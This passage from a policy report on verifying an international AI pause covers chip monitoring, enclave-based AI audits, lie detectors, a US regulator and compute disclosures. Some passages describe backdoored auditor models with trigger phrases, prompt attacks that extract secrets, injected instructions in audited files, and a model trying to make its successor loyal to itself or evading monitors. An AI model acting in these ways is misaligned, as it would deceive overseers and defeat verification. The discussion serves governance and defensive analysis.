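| Zero-knowledge proof | The same, without revealing the weights | 72 to 94 times the GPU time for each sampled reply | Both sides must trust complicated new code |
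| Current sensing | The chip's activity resembles permitted work | Sensors and a trustworthy reference recording | False alarms, and silent failure if the recording is corrupt |

### What is ready to install

Network taps are ordinary products. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, uses 60 devices to copy, timestamp and store its traffic, and about 100 American service providers have a commercial probe for lawful wiretaps. A treaty would need taps with logic that nobody can reprogram, and a filter that removes hidden signals from the traffic. Cankaya considers the filter one of the problems engineers could start on straight away. The recomputation room is still a design, and FlashProve and Kimpson's monitor are prototypes that nobody has tested against a determined government.

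Companies have some reason to pay for part of this themselves. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a meeting on AI verification, proving which version of a model is running looks feasible with current methods and would be commercially useful. Even before a treaty, a customer or auditor could use such a proof to confirm that a company was serving the same model that outside experts had tested, although a company's customers are much less dangerous opponents than a foreign intelligence service.

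In a real deployment, inspectors would have to fit out about 130,000 monitored groups of chips to cover the 200 million H100-equivalents that the AI Futures Project expects by 2029. This assumes that each group holds 300 chips and each chip is worth five H100s. Cankaya wants the retrofit to cost less than a tenth of what the hardware cost, and ideally less than a hundredth. At about $10,000 per H100-equivalent, the price that Plan A's declaration threshold implies, the world's chips would cost $2 trillion, so these limits would be $200 billion and $20 billion.

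Cankaya wants governments to be able to install the system within weeks or months. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* allows about a year, and argues that this could be enough time to stay ahead of people trying to get around it. Governments could disconnect the fast networks between racks sooner, since that requires no new technology. But to install the taps, they would need factories ready to make them, trained installers, and a test site where each side had already tried to defeat the other's equipment. If this work began only when the leaders signed the deal, many data centres would probably have to stay off for much of the first year.

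*Notes on software based compute usage verification* questions whether cryptography is worth the trouble. It proposes putting the chips in a data centre in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would set up each chip together. That seems a good way to keep a limited number of important services running during a pause. It would be a poor substitute for retrofitting 200 million H100-equivalents that already have buildings, power and customers, and somebody would still have to guard the chips after the technicians left. The notes accept that software checks could reduce the political will needed for a pause, since a government may find it easier to stop training if its companies can keep selling their existing models.

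### Preparing to verify training

Lui warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference-only checks, but doesn't consider them useless or recommend going straight to training verification. Inference checks could support an agreement to pause worldwide, whereas training checks would let companies keep training models within agreed limits, such as a maximum amount of computing for each run.

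If governments have only the first kind of tool, they can verify a complete stop but not a slowdown. Negotiators who wanted only a slowdown might then have to choose between banning all training and trusting each other. Plan A would face this problem because it restarts training in January 2030, within about a year of the deal. The inference-only equipment would therefore cover only the opening phase in any data centre that resumed training.

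The line between inference and training is also less clear than the rule implies. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at its tasks are ordinary inference, and only learning from them is training. A government could run a permitted model's attempts in a monitored data centre, where every record would pass the check, then do the training on hidden chips. Researchers can also keep using a permitted model to help invent better algorithms, even if they have to wait to test them at scale.

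These are good reasons to develop training verification early, but it isn't a realistic substitute in the first months of a deal. Training traffic is much heavier, the computation is harder to repeat exactly, and the rules require more judgement. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until better methods are ready. Governments could also begin with the audited reports of each company's compute use that *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes.

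*Zero knowledge verification frontier AI training* sketches a cryptographic alternative. The developer would prove how a run began, then prove steps throughout the run, and the system would continuously enforce rules the parties agreed beforehand. The proposal estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months to build and would add less than 10 per cent to the cost of training. A team that began in January 2027 and kept to that estimate would finish just as Plan A allows training to resume. But the proposal lists 13 unsolved research and engineering problems, so three years may be optimistic. Chips designed for verification would take six to ten years.

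## Auditing without exposing secrets, and lie detectors

Equipment inside known data centres can't detect hidden ones. To find those, inspectors would want to read a rival's purchase orders, electricity bills and military payrolls, or question the people who would know. No government would let foreign inspectors read those files, because the inspectors would learn far more than whether it was keeping the deal.

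In his list for the AI Futures Project, Larsen asks for faster work on two "AI Silver Bullet" technologies that could get around this. One is an audit in which an AI reads secret records and reports only an agreed answer. The other is the lie detector. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that companies should be setting up divisions to build the auditing tools. The evidence so far is much more encouraging for audits than for lie detectors.

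### How an AI could read secret files

The operators of an AI can erase everything it has read, whereas a human inspector can't forget a secret file. For example, American inspectors might want to know whether a Chinese ministry has sent AI chips to a secret site.

The two governments first agree on the question, the records to search, the model that will read them and the answers it may give. Each government then tests its own copy of the model, for instance on invented files, some of which contain a hidden violation.

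The model then goes into an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even its operator can't look into. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains how an enclave works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign messages that nobody else can forge. The enclave encrypts everything in its memory with a key that exists only while it is running. It also hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the results. Both governments compare these hashes with ones calculated from the approved software, and China releases its files only if they match.

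The ministry sends its records to the enclave over an encrypted link. The model reads them and picks one of the agreed answers, such as "consistent with the deal", "inconsistent" or "cannot tell". Both governments receive the answer, and the enclave erases everything else.

An answer chosen from three options carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, so 1,000 answers carry at most about 200 bytes, the length of a sentence or two. But short answers can still reveal a lot if the inspectors choose the questions freely. Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one location, such as a missile base, from a million. China would need a limit on the number of questions and a veto over each.

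Inspectors have secrets too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside tests of AI systems must protect the auditor's privacy as well as the owner's, and that current methods do this badly. An American agency with a tip about one warehouse wouldn't want to name the warehouse, since that could expose an informant. The governments could agree on a question with a hidden part, such as whether any AI chips went to an address on a list that only the inspectors can see. China would then rely on the limit on answers to stop the Americans from using the list to look for something else.

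### What each side has to trust

Both governments would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Trask and colleagues point out that an enclave fails if the manufacturer and the computer's operator work together against the user. China would find this risk much harder to dismiss than two companies renting a machine from a third might, because the leading suppliers of these chips, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, are all American, and the American government might have the keys.

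The United States would have the opposite worry, because China would probably insist on keeping the computer in China, where its engineers could attack the hardware. *AViD Workshop 2026*, the summary of the May meeting on AI verification, says that enclaves offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and probably aren't enough on their own against a state. At the meeting, Shahin Tajik presented ways to detect tampering from the physical properties of the hardware, and Quintus Kilbourn discussed open chip designs that outsiders could inspect more easily.

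The governments could also depend less on the chip by having an American computer and a Chinese one each run the auditing model on the same files. Both computers would be in the isolated room that Cankaya designed for rerunning chatbot replies, and only a short verdict would leave the room. China could destroy the American computer afterwards, because that computer would have read the files.

The model might be corrupt. Somebody could have trained it to approve any file that contains a certain phrase, and ordinary testing would be unlikely to find the phrase. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends defences at every stage of a model's development, including tamper-proof logs and filters for poisoned training data. Total research transparency would help because both governments could examine how the developer trained the model. They could also use an American model and a Chinese model, and investigate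 whenever the two disagreed.

The records are probably the weakest point. A government with a covert project would keep it out of the files or write false ones, and even a perfect auditor would find the false files consistent. Inspectors could ask for a hash of each record when it is created, which would expose later changes. They could also have the AI compare millions of records, far more than human inspectors could read, from organisations that don't normally coordinate, such as a bank, a power company and a chip factory. It would be hard to fake all of these consistently for years.

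### What the prototypes have done

*Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposed a way for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other to run safety tests in an enclave and publish signed results in a public registry. In August 2026, Google and several partners ran a test of this kind with real secrets. According to Trask and colleagues, one partner, a nonprofit auditor called the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts that no model had processed before. Google couldn't see the prompts, and AVERI couldn't see the model's weights. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the British government's AI safety institute had used only the old GPT-2 model and five rows of a biology dataset.

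The Google pilot still required a lot of trust in Google. Removing all of Google's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code it couldn't inspect. Google's own services also signed and verified the enclave's report. An auditor working with a willing company can reasonably accept this, but a rival government couldn't. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing costs do, and governments would presumably take even longer on both.

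AVERI's staff graded the answers themselves, so the pilot tested the sealed room but not an AI auditor. Duddu and He (2026) come closer to testing one in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. They put a small open model in an enclave to answer questions about private documents, and trained it to resist attempts to extract sensitive details. A second model checks each reply and rewrites it if it reveals any. When the documents form a database, the first model reads every record in the same order for every question, so that the computer's owner can't tell which ones were relevant.

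In their question-answering test, hostile prompts made the unprotected models reveal sensitive details word for word 57 to 100 per cent of the time. With both defences, this fell to about 1 per cent. Questions that asked for a secret indirectly, such as by having the model describe it or spell it out, still succeeded up to 5 per cent of the time. Producing a reply took two or three seconds, checking one took 8.6, and rewriting one took another 29.4. These delays are acceptable for an audit, though slow for a chatbot. Cryptographic methods that don't rely on a trusted chip can take about five minutes per token.

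A leak rate of 1 per cent would be too high for a treaty, because 1,000 replies would contain about ten leaks. But these models write free text, and a model limited to three answers has almost no way to spell out a name. A more serious gap is that the attacks came only from the people asking the questions. In a treaty, the owner of the records would be an attacker too, and could plant text in the files that instructs the model to report compliance.

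Small models also make mistakes. The best of the three scored about 0.8 out of 1 on reading comprehension with the defences on, which is too low to justify accusing a government. Larger models would do better, and enclaves are beginning to be able to run them. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described enclaves as better suited to checks on a single chip than to whole training runs. OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software ran the Google pilot, has since found that using an enclave adds only 5 to 7 per cent to the running time of a model with 744 billion parameters.

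The AViD summary lists confidential analysis by AI among the questions for future research. *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), the programme for the same meeting, includes the question of how to design such systems so that a failure is detectable. A company could start studying both questions now by giving an AI auditor a large archive of its own records. One team would hide a violation in the archive and try to fool the auditor, while another would try to extract secrets through the auditor's answers.

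### How well lie detectors work

Audits can't find what nobody wrote down, but the staff of a covert project and the officials who approved it know about it. A polygraph measures heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and sweating, on the theory that liars are afraid of getting caught. Scientific American's *The New Lie Detectors* notes that honest people may be just as afraid of a false reading, and that some liars can control their reactions.

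The Federation of American Scientists' *Quest for Truth* summarises a 2008 review by the JASONs, a group of scientists who advise the American government. They found that the polygraph can detect lies about a specific incident "at rates well above chance", but is not useful for screening. Most methods of measuring people's reactions from a distance were unproven. They also warned that cultural differences might make it extremely hard to judge a person's intent, which is discouraging for a test that Americans would give to Chinese officials and vice versa.

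The JASONs criticized voice stress analysis most harshly. The Federation of American Scientists quotes their joke that a cardboard box covered in foil would be cheaper and could still frighten people into telling the truth. Some of a lie detector's value comes from people believing it works, but governments could hardly bluff about a device after publishing its test results.

No one has yet shown that newer methods are much better. EyeDetect, a commercial system, looks for signs of lying in the eyes. The Intercept (2023) reports that a member of the manufacturer's advisory board was reluctant to use it in the field because the data was limited and came mostly from one laboratory. According to Biometric Update, the Pentagon's trials of eye-movement detection gave mixed results, but the work continued.

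The Pentagon wants $30.3 million for an AI lie detector to vet its staff (Stanciuc, 2026: *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*). Critics say the science doesn't support AI analysis of speech, voices or faces for this purpose. The responsible agency told Sternstein that its current research excludes large language models, facial expressions and vocal analysis (Sternstein, 2026: *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*). It didn't address other models that, according to its slides, search speech and writing for signs of deception.

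### Why most of the people flagged would be honest

Suppose a test is 90 per cent accurate, meaning it flags 90 per cent of liars and clears 90 per cent of honest people. Inspectors give it to 100,000 people, of whom 1 in 1,000 is lying. The test catches 90 of the 100 liars, but it also flags 9,990 of the 99,900 honest people. Fewer than 1 in 100 of those flagged are lying.

| Accuracy | Liars flagged, out of 100 | Honest people flagged, out of 99,900 | Share of those flagged who are lying |
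|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| 99% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 99.9% | about 100 | about 100 | 50% |
| 99.99% | about 100 | about 10 | 91% |

Testing the flagged people again would help if the errors were random. A second round would leave 81 liars and 999 honest people, and a third would leave 73 and 100. But someone whose nerves cause a false reading in one test will probably be nervous in the next. False readings can ruin lives even in ordinary criminal cases. MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020) describes Emmanuel Mervilus, a worker at the port of Newark who was wrongly convicted after failing a polygraph test.

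A 90 per cent accurate test would be more useful on a small group whose members would all know about a violation. If inspectors questioned 50 such officials, they would expect about 5 flags if the government was honest and 45 if it was cheating. Inspectors could distinguish the two cases even with a mediocre test, as long as its errors were independent. A cheating government would respond by telling fewer people. If only 5 of the 50 knew, inspectors would expect 9 flags, and an honest group would produce at least that many about 6 per cent of the time.

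### Who would control a working lie detector

Larsen thinks faster development of lie detectors would be good on balance, provided it happens openly, so that no single actor or government can capture the technology. A treaty would need this openness anyway, since China wouldn't accept results from a secret American device.

A government could also use the same device against its own people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that a few people could gain exclusive access to AI capabilities that would help them seize power. A reliable lie detector could be one such capability. A leader planning a coup could ask every officer whether they would obey an illegal order, then replace those who wouldn't. A dictator could ask every official about disloyal conversations, which would expose people who wanted to resist before they could find one another.

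Larsen's condition seems necessary but not sufficient. Openness would prevent one faction from having the only lie detector, but it wouldn't prevent repression, because a president can order a civil servant to take the test but not vice versa. A public design would also be available to every dictatorship.

A bad lie detector would also be dangerous if officials trusted it. The Guardian's *The race to create a perfect lie detector* (2019) raises the question of what happens if states and employers come to trust a technology that is biased or doesn't work. A government that wanted a purge might even prefer an inaccurate test, because it would provide a scientific-looking reason to dismiss almost anyone.

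### What a treaty would require

A treaty could rely on a lie detector that misses many liars, as long as it very rarely accuses honest people. If inspectors questioned five members of a covert project and had an even chance of catching each, they would catch at least one 97 per cent of the time, assuming the government hadn't coached all five to beat the test. False accusations also add up over many interviews. With 10,000 interviews a year, keeping false accusations to about one a year would require a test that wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 honest people.

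To show with 95 per cent confidence that a test was that good, researchers would have to try it on about 30,000 honest people with no false alarms. They would need subjects from both countries, and would have to know for certain who was telling the truth. They would also have to test it on liars who had trained to beat the device and had something serious to lose, which laboratory studies rarely do.

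Even then, a failed test should lead only to a search of records or a visit to a site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks compliance with nuclear agreements but mainly leaves enforcement to states. Inspectors using lie detectors could work the same way, with no power to punish anyone.

The treaty should also specify which officeholders must take the test and exactly what they can be asked, so that an examiner could ask about hidden chips but not about party loyalty. An enclave could enforce this by running the detector only on questions that both governments had signed, and by releasing only the result. This would protect officials from misuse of the treaty's machines. A government could still build another machine from the published design, so each country would also need to ban the use of lie detectors to test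 political loyalty. Such a ban would offer little protection where courts can't overrule the government.

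## Designing a US regulator and auditing company computing

Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies, so a US regulator would have to decide which experiments and training runs American developers may carry out. The authors are especially unsure about this part of the plan. In his list for the AI Futures Project, Larsen writes that a better regulator than the one they propose should form accurate beliefs about AI, resist capture by the companies, give its own staff good incentives, and appeal to people who already hold power.

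### Outside assessors and a limit on risk

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project describes its preferred regulator, which would rely more on outside experts than on civil servants. The government would appoint several independent organisations and give each the same access to a frontier company as an employee. Each would study what the company planned to do over the coming period and estimate the chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company to keep its average below a limit.

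The example limit is a 1 per cent chance of takeover per company per month. AI 2040: Plan A supposes that going from automated coding to AI that dominates top human experts would take a year and a half at full speed, with a 75 per cent chance of takeover. Good regulation might reduce that chance to 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies at the limit, the total chance reaches 40 per cent after about 17 months. But regulation is supposed to lengthen the transition. If it lasted 30 months, the same limit would permit a 60 per cent chance of takeover, and the government would have to lower the limit to about 0.6 per cent to keep the total at 40 per cent.

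The team admits that its risk limit of 1 per cent a month is enormously high. It is about 14,000 times the rate allowed by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Companies might still struggle to meet the limit, because they would need convincing plans for events such as a training run that produces a far more capable model than expected.

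Limiting risk directly has the advantage of rewarding safety as well as slowness. A company could earn permission to move faster by using a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read. If it caught a model trying to make the next model loyal to itself, it would have a strong reason to withdraw that model, which a general speed limit would not give it.

Assessors would need time to prepare, so the team suggests starting with simpler rules. The government could pause progress by requiring companies to use all their compute for serving customers. Later it could require at least 70 per cent of compute to go to customers and 25 per cent to published safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making AI more capable. Alternatively, it could forbid companies from using models less than about nine months old for AI research.

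### Lessons from aviation and finance

Like the FAA, AI assessors would know much less than the companies they check. The FAA authorises manufacturers' own employees to do much of its certification work. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing made a piece of flight-control software more powerful, and important FAA officials did not know. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

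The assessors in Plan A would not work for the company and could inspect its systems themselves, which is a real improvement. They would still need the company's staff to explain those systems, and some would hope to work there one day. The team expects companies to pressure the assessors to call their AIs safe, and says it is difficult to build an institution that can withstand this.

A regulator modeled on one in finance may be easier to set up. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported that the industry and the administration could soon converge on a regulator like FINRA, the private body that supervises American brokers. Brokers fund FINRA through fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it. A private body can pay more than the civil service, which would help it hire people who understand AI.

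But FINRA, which examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage, had no authority over the investment-advice business where he ran an enormous fraud. A regulator that could inspect only the AI products on sale would similarly miss AI that a company uses internally. The AI Now Institute's *I. Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* explains that the Food and Drug Administration's powers over medicines begin when a company markets a drug, and raises the question of whether a company that builds AI only for internal use would count as part of the AI market. In an intelligence explosion, the most dangerous AI may be doing research inside the company that built it, months before anyone can buy it. A regulator's powers should therefore cover any company with large amounts of compute, whether or not it is selling anything.

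It also matters who chooses the auditors. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft federal bill that would require each frontier developer to retain a private auditor licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that tests AI models. The auditor would judge whether the company's safety measures were adequate, whereas a recent Illinois law only has auditors check whether a company follows its own rules. But if companies can choose and pay their own auditors, a lenient auditor will win more business. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to grade the banks' own mortgage securities. The team's design is better on this point because every company would face the same assessors. A fee on compute could fund them without giving any company a say in who they were.

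It is harder to give the assessors themselves good incentives. An assessor who stops a safe project makes powerful enemies immediately, while nobody can prove that an estimate of takeover risk was too low until it is too late. The government could also ask assessors to forecast smaller events, such as whether a company will catch a model evading its monitors in the next three months, and give more weight to assessors who forecast well. This would reward accuracy, but assessors who are good at predicting minor incidents may not be good at predicting an unprecedented disaster.

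### Why a president might create it

In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) favours a commission of about five members, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, over an agency with a single head, like the Environmental Protection Agency, because several members would bring more perspectives and deliberate more. Sunstein sees a good argument for making the commission independent of the president, but thinks Congress probably lacks the constitutional power to do so. The Supreme Court recently rejected nearly all independent agencies apart from the Federal Reserve. A president could promise not to dismiss members without cause, but no court would enforce the promise.

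This matters a great deal for the team's preferred design. If a president could replace the officials who choose the assessors, he could use inflated risk estimates to punish a company he disliked, and the bias would be hard to prove. The team recognises this danger and points out that limits on compute apply equally to every company, and that corruption would be easier to catch with such limits because a company has either kept to its limit or exceeded it.

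A new regulator would probably also need the president's signature. The team thinks that the government could order a pause today with little preparation, but that creating an agency with the power to compel audits may require an act of Congress. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both chambers from January and that their leaders want an AI bill. But Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so supporters would need many Republican votes.

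The president and the companies would more readily accept a regulator that builds on what they already support. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) recommends strengthening CAISI as the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. The White House has also backed outside evaluators inside AI companies, in an accord with the industry. Such a regulator would pass Larsen's test of appealing to people in power, but this would make it harder to pass the test of resisting capture, because those people would have the most influence over it.

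### Reforming a government under pressure

Larsen also asks for reforms that would help the whole government work better. He expects an intelligence explosion to bring tens of trillions of dollars of economic pressure from industry against regulation and immense public pressure for it. He thinks the upheaval may allow reforms that nobody could pass today.

Hiring is the easiest place to start. Federal agencies take about 100 days on average to fill a job, and the standard pay scale stops a little below $200,000, far less than a leading AI researcher earns. Congress could let an AI regulator pay market salaries and hire within weeks. Congress would also need to stop officials from going straight to work for the companies they had regulated, although this would deter some good candidates.

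Laws take much longer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, wants Congress to set up a bipartisan commission, and cites the one that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a precedent for building consensus quickly. But Congress created that commission 14 months after the attacks, and the resulting reform of the intelligence agencies became law more than three years after them. A process that took as long from today would end in early 2030, when AI automates coding in the scenario. Baird also wants some measures immediately, including independent reviewers inside companies, and Sunstein suggests that a new regulator report on the risks within 90 days.

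The most extreme reform Larsen mentions is a constitutional amendment, which needs the approval of two-thirds of each chamber of Congress and 38 of the 50 states. In 1971, the states ratified the amendment lowering the voting age to 18 in about 100 days, so ratification can be fast when nearly everybody agrees. An amendment to protect an AI regulator from the president would be more divisive. A crisis that could get it passed might also help a leader who wanted fewer limits on his own power, and a bad amendment would be very hard to repeal.

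Making decisions before the crisis seems more promising. Congress could pass emergency powers that take effect when AI reaches a specified capability and expire unless Congress renews them. The AI Futures Project recommends that the government and companies also try out its proposed rules now, vet individual auditors, and agree on what the auditors may see. None of this requires a constitutional amendment, and most of it would be useful even if the international deal never happened.

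### Reporting what the chips are doing

In November, the team followed its August proposals with a plan for verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), which are regular, externally audited reports on how a company uses its compute. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost every way of slowing AI, short of switching the chips off, depends on these disclosures.

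Suppose the government forbids companies to use their newest models for AI research. A company could secretly run its newest model on chips that it had left off the list it gave the auditor, or had listed as serving customers. Even an auditor who inspected every listed research job would then find only old models. The auditor therefore has to check both how the company uses the listed chips and that it has no others. A rule that companies must monitor their AIs requires the same checks, since a company could leave monitoring off on hidden chips.

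Lifland wants to slow software research as well as training runs. If the government only delayed training, researchers would keep finding improvements that no model was using yet, and the next run could bring a sudden jump in capability. China could also steal the unused improvements. Lifland has only medium confidence in the overall argument, but this part is convincing if research on small models carries over to large ones.

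Under the reporting system Dean and Larsen describe, the company would log every job on its chips in a database and measure it in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). An entry for a research job would include its owner, code and data. An entry for inference would include the account, the model, the amount of text and a transcript, unless the company had agreed with the customer not to keep one. Entries would also link to one another. If an AI agent launched an experiment, for example, an auditor could follow the link from the experiment to the agent and count both as research.

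The company would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs into "capabilities" work, which makes AI more capable, and everything else. The company would also estimate how much compute was idle because of breakdowns, spare machines or new racks not yet running.

It might publish the results every two weeks, along with its methods, its conversion rates, and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Each report would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the compute for such projects had actually gone to capabilities work, the sample would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one misclassified project. Readers would still have to recognise any such project from the company's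 description.

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by including the reports in the safety frameworks that SB 53, California's frontier AI law, already requires. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the way California applies the law to influence AI governance well beyond the state. But SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, tiny for a company that spends billions on chips. Dean and Larsen want to move the reports as soon as possible into financial disclosures or a stronger regulation, where a false statement would cost much more. They expect chief executives and boards to check the numbers carefully once those executives and boards could be liable for them.

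### From 66 per cent to 20

In Dean and Larsen's example, a company at first devotes 66 per cent of its compute to capabilities research, including 2 per cent that serves customers while also producing training data. Another 19 per cent only serves customers, 4 per cent screens for misuse, 4 per cent goes to other research, and 7 per cent is idle. Under pacing, capabilities research falls to 20 per cent and serving customers rises to 51 per cent. The company can therefore earn money from most of the chips it moves out of research, as long as customers want that much more AI at a profitable price.

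A limit on the share of compute used for research weakens as the company buys more chips. The AI Futures Project's forecast implies that the world's stock of compute roughly doubles each year. If the company's compute grew at that rate, then after about 21 months 20 per cent of it would equal 66 per cent of the original amount. To keep research slow for longer, a regulator would have to keep lowering the share or set an absolute limit, which the team lists as an option in its August proposals.

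Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not hold up against a company determined to evade it. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6 per cent even against such a company. If this means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, the error would matter more under a strict limit than under a loose one. Larsen's earlier estimate used a rule of thumb that a tenfold cut in research compute makes progress six times slower. The table applies this rule to a company that starts at 66 per cent.

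| Limit on capabilities research | True share if the company hides 6 points | Intended slowdown | Actual slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 2.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 10% | 16% | 4.3 times | 3.0 times |
| 5% | 11% | 7.4 times | 4.0 times |

Under the 20 per cent limit, cheating would undo a modest part of the slowdown. The August proposals would leave only 5 per cent for capabilities work, and a company could then more than double that work without being caught. The 6 per cent figure is an estimate for a system that nobody has built, so a trial at a real company, with a team trying to fool the auditors, would be very useful.

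### Separating capabilities work from safety work

The same research often makes AI both safer and more capable. Safety researchers helped develop a method of training models on human feedback, partly to make the models follow people's wishes. Companies then used it to turn language models into popular chatbots. Similarly, research into why a model gives wrong answers may make it both more honest and more capable.

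Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. They accept that many cases will be unclear, but they don't think the exact boundary matters as long as a company can't use compute from the other categories to make large capability gains.

A broad definition makes evasion harder, but it could discourage some of the most useful safety research. Under a 20 per cent limit, an experiment that helped both safety and capabilities would compete for compute with one that helped only capabilities. A company in a race would probably choose the second. The limit therefore needs a separate requirement for safety research, which again raises the problem of deciding what qualifies.

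The August proposals handle this by requiring companies to publish the safety work instead of asking an official to classify it. A company that used this compute to improve its products would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. The team would first set the share at 5 per cent of compute, low enough that little would go wrong if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raise it to 25 per cent if the rule worked.

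Publication would also lead companies to avoid using their best models and code in experiments that rivals could read about, so the research might reveal less about the systems that matter most. The team would let companies withhold some details, such as a model's design, and ask auditors for further exceptions. Another of its proposals would keep the safety research private and have auditors estimate how much it could improve the company's frontier models. That would protect trade secrets, but it would require the difficult technical judgements that publication was supposed to avoid.

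### Amodei's outline and the charge of capture

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. He thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

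The outline and the team's August proposals both include outsiders working inside the companies and a delay before a new model can help build the next one. Amodei suggests a delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days for a much stronger model, and the team suggests about nine months. Lifland's argument applies to either rule, since an auditor can't verify the delay without knowing what all the company's chips are doing.

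*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Critics suspected Anthropic of wanting rules that serve its own interests even before the outline appeared. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, publicly accused the company of running a "regulatory capture" strategy. Baird considers it a strong sign of danger that AI developers are asking for regulation, because industries rarely do. But established companies sometimes welcome rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow, and the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit.

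Amodei (2026) acknowledges this kind of criticism in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that preceded the outline, writing that Anthropic had long advocated regulation even when people accused it of hype or capture. The November essay adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and has begun to follow the proposed rules voluntarily. This is some evidence that Anthropic's leaders are sincere, but a law they believe in can still favour their company.

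The charge is more persuasive against some parts of the outline than others. Audits and risk assessments cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so they could protect the leaders unless the law exempted developers with little compute. The delay before using a new model in research has the opposite effect, because it most restricts the company with the best unreleased model. The industry would also benefit greatly from a federal law that overrode all state rules. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a policy framework with the same title as Amodei's essay, proposes a narrower override that would leave the states free to regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection.

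## Modelling economic growth, robots and the AI industry

Plan A slows AI research but still projects the fastest economic growth in history. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the scenario, GDP is growing by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33, and only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. AIs and robots do most of the work, and a citizen's dividend replaces wages. Most economists do not expect growth or job losses on anything like this scale.

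### Growth of 3 per cent or 85

Mainstream economists expect growth to stay near 3 per cent a year. In his list for the AI Futures Project, Larsen expects explosive growth. If governments fail to regulate AI, he expects it to be much more extreme than in the scenario. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as an increase in world output of more than 30 per cent a year.

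An economy that grows at a constant annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (mainstream forecast) | 23 years | 1.3 times today's |
| 30% (Davidson's threshold) | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| 85% (Plan A in 2032–33) | 1.1 years | 470 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times |

Both sides can cite history. Output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, but Davidson points out that growth in world output accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years. For most of that time, a richer world could feed more people, who did more work and had more ideas. This feedback weakened when people in richer countries began having fewer children. AI might restore it, because a profitable company can buy more AIs and robots.

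A textbook equation shows why this matters:

output = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

K is the stock of machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is the level of technology. If an economy doubles K but has no more workers, output rises by only 26 per cent. If robots can do the workers' jobs, factories can make L as well, and doubling both doubles output. Growth then depends on how fast the economy can copy its own equipment:

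growth = s × a − d

Here a is the yearly output from each dollar of equipment, s is the share of output that people reinvest, and d is the share of equipment that wears out each year. If a dollar of equipment yields 80 cents of output a year and 5 per cent of equipment wears out each year, reinvesting a fifth of output gives yearly growth of 11 per cent, reinvesting half gives 35 per cent, and reinvesting everything gives 75 per cent.

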